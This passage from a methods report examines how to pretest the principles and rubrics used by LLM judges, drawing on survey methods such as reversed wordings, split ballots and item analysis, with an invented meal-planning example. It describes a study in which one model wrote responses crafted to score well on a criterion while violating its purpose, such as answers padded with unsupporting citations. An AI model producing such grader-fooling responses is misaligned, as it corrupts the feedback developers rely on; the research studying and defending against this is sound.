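Reversing every item roughly halved the bias, but the standard mixture had at least as much bias as the all-positive version. This makes sense because making a good impression is different from tending to agree. A model that describes itself favorably agrees with flattering items and disagrees with unflattering ones. After reverse-scoring, both answers raise its score, so balancing the wording cannot remove this bias, just as it cannot remove leniency.

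The halving is harder to explain. If the tendency to agree had grown with the batch size, it would have raised the shift on positive items and lowered it on reversed ones, but the mixed version should then have fallen between 0.38 and 0.76, and it did not. GPT-4 may instead have misread some items in the fully reversed version, which contained negations. By the formula above, misreading a quarter of the items would halve the shift (1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5). This explanation would fit the standard version's result only if the reverse-keyed items in that version were easier to read, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also dates from 2023 and concerns self-description, so it is weak evidence about today's judges.

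No published experiment seems to have averaged opposite wordings of a criterion and compared the result with human judgements. Researchers have balanced other features of the judge's prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varies the order of the score descriptions in a rubric, and Kim and colleagues averaged over usual and reversed number scales, but neither study reverses the criterion itself.

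### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Instead of relying on the bias to cancel, a researcher can estimate it for each respondent. Primi and colleagues did this with a simple average. Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman (2006), in *Random intercept item factor analysis*, put it into the statistical model. Ordinary factor analysis assumes that an item has the same baseline for everyone. Their version gives each respondent a baseline of their own:

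answer = item baseline + λθ + b + error

Here λ is the item's loading, positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reverse-keyed ones, while b raises or lowers all of a respondent's answers together. *On the meaning of the latent variables in the CT-C(M–1) model* (Geiser, Eid and Nussbeck, 2008) describes this approach as a way to model personal response styles. *A new model for Acquiescence* (Plieninger and Heck, 2018) notes that models like this treat agreeing too much and disagreeing too much as opposite ends of one dimension. That assumption could fail for a judge that agrees too much on some criteria and disagrees too much on others.

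A developer does not need to write an opposite for every criterion. They could estimate b from a set of paired criteria and subtract it from the ratings on unpaired ones. This needs a fair number of pairs. If the random error on a rating has a variance of 0.75, an estimate from one pair is typically off by about 0.6 points, more than the bias of 0.5 it is meant to remove. With ten pairs, the typical error is about 0.2. The pairs should also cover unrelated subjects, or the estimate will partly reflect the response's content.

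A single judge has one overall b, which the developer can measure directly with paired wordings. To find out whether the bias varies by response or judge, the developer needs every judge to rate every response on every criterion in both wordings, and to repeat the requests to measure random variation. With 200 responses, 20 criteria, two wordings, three judges and two repetitions, that comes to 48,000 ratings. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) uses part of this design. It keeps the rubric fixed and divides the variation in grades between the answers, the judges, and the interaction of the two. Because it doesn't vary the wording, it cannot distinguish a judge that agrees too readily from one that is lenient.

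Correcting the bias with human labels is simpler. If a judge's ratings average 0.5 points above people's ratings of the same responses, the developer can subtract 0.5. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that LLM-Rubric, an earlier system that maps a judge's answers to individual people's labels, would remove this kind of offset. The correction covers leniency as well as acquiescence and needs no reversed wordings. However, subtracting a constant doesn't change which response scores higher.

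### When to average and when to compare

Averaging opposite wordings makes most sense for evaluations that report a level, such as how polite a model's replies are on average. The rating scale should leave room above and below the typical score, the criterion should have a natural antonym, and a trial should show that the judge rarely scores the antonym in the wrong direction. Averaging also makes sense for comparing responses if the judge's tendency to agree varies more between responses than its misreadings do. Without evidence of that, the developer is better off using the clearer wording alone.

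With yes/no criteria, averaging mostly turns contradictions into half marks. A judge that answers yes to both a criterion and its strict negation gives the response 0.5, whatever the response contains. It is more useful to look at the contradictions themselves. These are the verdicts that different faults would produce, with the answer to the criterion first and the answer to its negation second:

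| Judge | Response satisfies the criterion | Response fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes, no | No, yes |
| Always agrees | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| Always disagrees | No, no | No, no |
| Reads the negation backwards | Yes, yes | No, no |
| Always lenient | Yes, no | Yes, no |

Real judges have milder versions of these faults, so the developer would look at how often each pattern occurs. A surplus of "yes, yes" on responses that people have marked as failures suggests acquiescence. If "yes, yes" appears on good responses and "no, no" on bad ones, the judge is probably misreading the negation, and rewriting the negation is better than averaging the two answers. This check works only if the second wording strictly negates the first, because an accurate judge can answer "no" to both "polite" and "rude".

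A summary score also shouldn't use an average that hides the bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) calculates accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no, then reports the lower figure. A model that always answers yes gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so it scores 0% rather than the mean of 50%.

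A judge can pass this check and still be inaccurate. The lenient judge in the table never contradicts itself, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with the ratings of a human panel. A contradiction shows that at least one verdict is wrong, so a developer can keep that response out of the training data or send it to a person. When the two verdicts are consistent, only a human label can show whether they are right.

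## Can principles be pretested as survey questions are?

Survey researchers try out a questionnaire on a small scale before sending it to thousands of people. Four of their pretests have a counterpart for judge models:

| Pretest | In a survey | With a judge model | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Specialists read the items and look for faults | People or models check the principle against a list of faults | Faults visible on the page, such as two questions in one |
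| Cognitive interview | Respondents explain how they understood an item | A person reads the judge's reasons | Misunderstandings |
| Split ballot | Random halves of the sample get different wordings | The judge assesses the same cases under two wordings | Wordings that change the answers |
| Item analysis | Researchers drop items that fail to separate people who differ | The developer checks whether verdicts separate responses known to differ | Items and principles that measure little |

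### Expert review

Experts can find a double-barreled item in seconds, but they can't tell from reading it whether the fault affects the answers. The evidence that their corrections help is mixed. Cutting a double-barreled question to one part sometimes made it more valid in Menold's experiments, but a simplified personality questionnaire was no better than the original.

Roy, Pujari and colleagues at Amazon (2026) automated the review in *PReMISE*. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each criterion measured a single behavior, did not contradict itself, could be judged from the conversation, gave concrete conditions for high and low scores, and made clear where it applied. The team reviewed reusable rubrics from six methods, most of which derive criteria from people's choices between responses. They also measured how often judges using each rubric picked the response that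 people had preferred.

Rubrics that passed more checks did not produce better verdicts. The rubrics that passed the fewest averaged 2.12 checks out of five, and judges using them agreed with people 68.2% of the time. The team's own first rubrics passed an average of 4.21 checks but had the lowest agreement of the six, 65.0%. A revised version passed 4.45, more than any other, and agreed with people 64.8% of the time. The rubrics also differed in content, so these results don't show that passing more checks does harm, but a developer can't treat passing them as evidence that a principle works.

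### Asking the respondent

Cognitive interviews can explain answers that look like mistakes, such as rejecting both "I am tall" and "I am short", but they are better for finding possible problems than for confirming them. Researchers usually interview only a few people, so they learn that a misreading occurs but not how often. People can also give a sensible explanation for an answer they reached in some other way.

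The developer can ask a judge model for a reason with each verdict and read the reasons for verdicts that disagree with human labels. The reasons might show, for example, that the judge requires both parts of a criterion joined by "or". But they are weak evidence, because a judge can give a correct reason and then a wrong verdict. One of Han and Kim's judges wrote that the counselor had summarized the conversation but still marked the rule as violated.

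Asking a judge model for its reasons can also change its verdicts, so the reasons a developer reads may not explain the labels the judge produces when it isn't asked for them. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an openly released Swiss language model, describes a judge whose prompt ended "Don't think or explain. Answer with only the number." That judge gave no reasons, and any it gave under a different prompt might not explain its original answers.

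Asking the judge in advance how it would apply a principle is probably even less reliable. In the study by Contreras, models' descriptions of their own behavior were unreliable. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded. The questions were about chatbot habits rather than how a judge reads a principle, but the results give little reason to trust the judge's account.

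### Split ballots

A split ballot assigns wordings at random, so any difference between the halves that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. Rugg found the 21-point gap between "allow" and "forbid" this way. Because the method doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the question, it is the most convincing of the four for showing that wording matters, but it can't show which wording gives the truer answer.

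Survey researchers need two groups to compare wordings because a person who has answered one version may remember it when answering the other. A judge model has no memory of earlier requests, so a developer can test it on the same cases with both wordings. As in the tests of reversed rating scales, the developer must also repeat identical requests as a baseline.

Suppose the judge passes a response with probability p under one wording and q under the other. The chances that two runs disagree are:

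- two runs of the first wording: 2p(1 − p)
- two runs of the second wording: 2q(1 − q)
- one run of each: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the first two chances from the third leaves (p − q)². If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the three chances are 18%, 48% and 42%. The average for identical requests is already 33%, so only 9 points of the 42% are due to wording. Those 9 points are the square of the 0.3 difference between p and q.

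Roy and colleagues ran the judge five times on each of 500 pairs of responses. At least one run differed from the majority on 14% to 38% of pairs, depending on the rubric. They also wrote five paraphrases of each criterion, and the judge's results under different paraphrases correlated at 0.37 to 0.70. Because one result is a percentage and the other a correlation, they don't show how much of the variation between paraphrases came from the wording rather than from rerunning the judge.

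The team also reran cases that the judge had got wrong, and about 60% came out right with no change to the rubric. A developer who rewrote a principle and retested it only on the failed cases could therefore think that the rewrite had fixed most of them when it had done nothing. To avoid this, the developer should retest all the cases, including those the judge first got right. Roy and colleagues reduced the noise in their main comparison by taking the majority result of five runs.

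Comparing many versions at once creates a similar problem because the best score will be partly due to luck, so a developer should confirm the winner on new cases. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compared 339 constitutions for robots on a single benchmark, including automatically amended versions of texts that people had written. One with only 32 lines scored 82.3%, while minimal instructions such as "You Decide" scored around 50%. The constitutions differed in length and content, so this was not a test of wording alone.

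### Does the principle separate good responses from bad?

In a survey, item analysis usually means checking how well each item agrees with the others and dropping those that don't fit. This makes a questionnaire more consistent, but not necessarily more valid.

Contreras shows that items can be highly consistent with one another and still not measure what they are meant to. Of the 300 items for language models, 240 were statements to agree or disagree with, and the rest described scenarios. Contreras kept the 100 statements that were strongly related to one factor (a loading of at least 0.40) and weakly related to the others (below 0.30). The five resulting scales had internal consistencies of 0.93 to 0.97, and the same factors appeared when Contreras analysed the other half of the runs. But for guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, the models' scores had a correlation of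 −0.14 with those ratings.

Developers can do better by comparing a principle's verdicts with an outside standard. A simple measure is

discrimination = pass rate for good responses − pass rate for bad responses

If 95% of good responses and 90% of bad ones satisfy a principle, its discrimination is only 0.05, so it does little to separate good responses from bad. To calculate discrimination, the developer needs responses whose quality is already known, for example from people's choices between them.

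*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) used such choices to select principles. Given pairs of responses and the one a person had chosen from each, a language model proposed principles that might explain the choices. The researchers grouped similar principles and kept one from each group. A model then voted for the response each principle favored in every pair, with "not relevant" as a third option. A principle was kept if more of its votes matched people's choices than contradicted them and it applied to at least 10% of the pairs. The best five formed the constitution. C3AI, by contrast, selected principles partly for how consistently they grouped with one another.

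In the hardest test, Findeis and colleagues reversed people's choices, so the principles had to steer the judge, GPT-4o, against its usual preferences. GPT-4o matched 26.9% of the reversed choices without principles, 66.4% with principles selected by testing, and 40.8% with candidate principles picked at random. Results varied considerably between runs, but testing clearly helped. On the original choices, GPT-4o did slightly better without principles (72.6%) than with them (68.5%).

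Selecting principles this way also reproduces people's biases. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97.1% of the pairs in one large collection and matched 57.1% of the relevant choices. It would meet both thresholds, though few developers would want to train a model on it.

Roy and colleagues applied a similar rule to the criteria in their first rubrics. They dropped any criterion that did not favor the preferred response often enough. Some criteria about length, for example, separated many pairs but favored the preferred response only about half the time. Agreement with people rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, even though the new rubrics passed fewer of the expert-style checks. But judges with no rubric did just as well. In the five of six combinations of judge and prompt where they gave usable answers, they averaged 68.7%, compared with 68.5% for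 judges with the improved rubrics. Item analysis had removed harmful criteria, but the remaining ones added little to what the judges were already using.

Developers can also make bad responses on purpose. In *Apertus*, the model Qwen3-32B made a good answer worse over several rounds, so the correct order was known. The same model then judged the answers against a charter of 11 articles. It ordered them slightly better when it compared two at a time than when it rated each from 1 to 9. The test shows little about the charter's wording, because a judge that ignored the charter and rated general quality could have passed it. Because one model did both tasks, the judge also had to detect only the kinds of faults it would add itself. A more informative test would use responses that each violate one article, for example by claiming to be human, and check whether the judge detects the violation.

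Roy and colleagues made the bad responses deliberately deceptive. One model wrote responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, such as an answer full of citations that don't support its claims. They counted a response as a successful attack if the judge gave it at least 7 out of 10 and another model confirmed the violation. They rewrote the criteria using a fixed list of edits, including splitting a criterion and adding a "do not reward" clause. They accepted an edit only if it reduced successful attacks without lowering agreement between judges on a set of development cases.

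Successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement with people's preferences hardly changed (65.0% to 64.9%). Testing on a set of ordinary responses would therefore not have revealed the improvement. The confirming model was imperfect, though. When people checked 42 responses, they agreed with 16 of the 22 violations it had flagged.

### A worked example

This example and all its numbers are invented. The developer of a meal-planning assistant drafts the principle "The response does not ignore the user's budget and allergies."

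An expert review finds two requirements and a negation that makes them ambiguous. A plan that fits the budget but contains peanuts, which the user is allergic to, doesn't ignore both things, so a literal reader could pass it. The developer wants both requirements met and writes two alternatives:

- **Affirmative:** "The response respects the user's budget and allergies."
- **Split:** "Every dish is free of the allergens the user named" and "The response states a total cost within the user's budget." A program passes the response only if both verdicts are yes.

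The split version adds a requirement that the plan state its total, so a cheap plan without one now fails. The developer accepts this because users need the total to check the plan, but includes a total in every test plan so that the comparison is fair to the draft.

People label 200 plans, 50 of each kind in the table below. The judge assesses every plan five times under each wording, and the majority verdict counts. That takes 4,000 requests, because the split version needs two per plan. These are the numbers of plans that pass:

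| Plans (50 of each) | Correct verdict | Draft | Affirmative | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and within budget | Pass | 48 | 48 | 47 |
| Safe but over budget | Fail | 31 | 12 | 4 |
| Within budget but with an allergen | Fail | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Over budget and with an allergen | Fail | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The wordings differ mainly on the 100 plans that meet one requirement but not the other. The draft gets 47 of these right, the affirmative version 80, and the split version 94. The developer would have seen almost no difference from the first and last rows alone.

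Comparing single runs also shows that the difference between the two wordings isn't noise. Two runs of the draft disagree on 8% of plans and two runs of the split version on 4%, an average of 6%. A run of the draft and a run of the split version disagree on 30%, which is 24 points more. The judge's reasons for passing some of the unsafe plans include "The plan takes the budget into account," which fits the suspected misreading.

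The developer wrote the decision rule before the test. A rewrite replaces the draft if it meets three conditions:

1. It is more accurate on the 100 mixed plans by more than chance would explain.
2. It fails at most two more of the 50 good plans than the draft does.
3. It meets the first two conditions again on new plans and with a second judge.

For the first condition, the developer counts the plans that only the rewrite gets right (r) and those that only the draft gets right (d). A common rough test requires r − d to be larger than 2√(r + d). For the split version, r is 50 and d is 3, so the difference is 47, far above the required 14.6. The split version also fails only one more good plan than the draft, so it goes on to the third condition. Because an allergen can kill, the developer might also set a separate limit on unsafe plans that pass, and two out of 50 could be too many.

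Detecting a smaller improvement takes more cases. If r were 8 and d were 3, the difference of 5 would be less than the required 6.6. With 400 mixed plans and the same rates, r would be 32 and d 12, and the difference of 20 would exceed the required 13.3.

### Where pretests fall short

A principle can produce consistent verdicts that are wrong. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, the rubrics from Inverse Constitutional AI had the second-highest agreement between judges, but attackers fooled the judge most often when it used them, in 51.7% of attempts. Attackers succeeded least often, in 29.7% of attempts, against the rubrics with the lowest agreement, though perhaps only because the criteria in those rubrics rarely applied.

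Public approval of a principle doesn't settle the matter either. *Apertus* asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article of the charter. Of the non-neutral answers, 97.3% were favorable. But each article contained several clauses and allowed only one answer, and a yes always meant approval. Pretests are meant to catch both faults, and some of the agreement could be acquiescence.

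Rewriting a principle to make it easier to judge can also change what it requires. One of the model edits in *PReMISE* replaces "Shows good reasoning ability" with "Identifies assumptions, derives intermediate steps, and states conclusions that follow from stated premises." The second version is easier to check, but a short, well-reasoned answer could fail it, and training on it could make a model spell out its assumptions in every reply.

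A language model may not be able to tell whether two wordings mean the same thing. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), a model rated the similarity of constitutions from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged only 5.8 when it compared one constitution with itself. Differences in the format of the principles may explain part of this. A better check is to have people apply both wordings to borderline responses and discuss the ones where their verdicts differ.

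Finally, a wording that works with one judge may fail with another. With the same constitutions, GPT-4o matched 66.4% of the reversed choices, while GPT-3.5-Turbo matched only 39.5%. GPT-3.5-Turbo was a weaker model, and two Claude models followed one of the constitutions much better than it did, though less well than GPT-4o. Compared with using no rubric, the improved rubrics in *PReMISE* slightly raised one large judge's agreement with people but lowered agreement for the smaller Qwen3-32B.

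Judges that mostly agree can still apply different standards. In *VIAS* (2026), a second judge from another model family gave the same label as the first in 87.6% of 41,376 cases, but its compliance scores were 16 to 17 points lower where the two sets can be compared. A developer who replaces the judge should therefore repeat the pretest, which takes little work if the labelled responses from the first pretest are still available.
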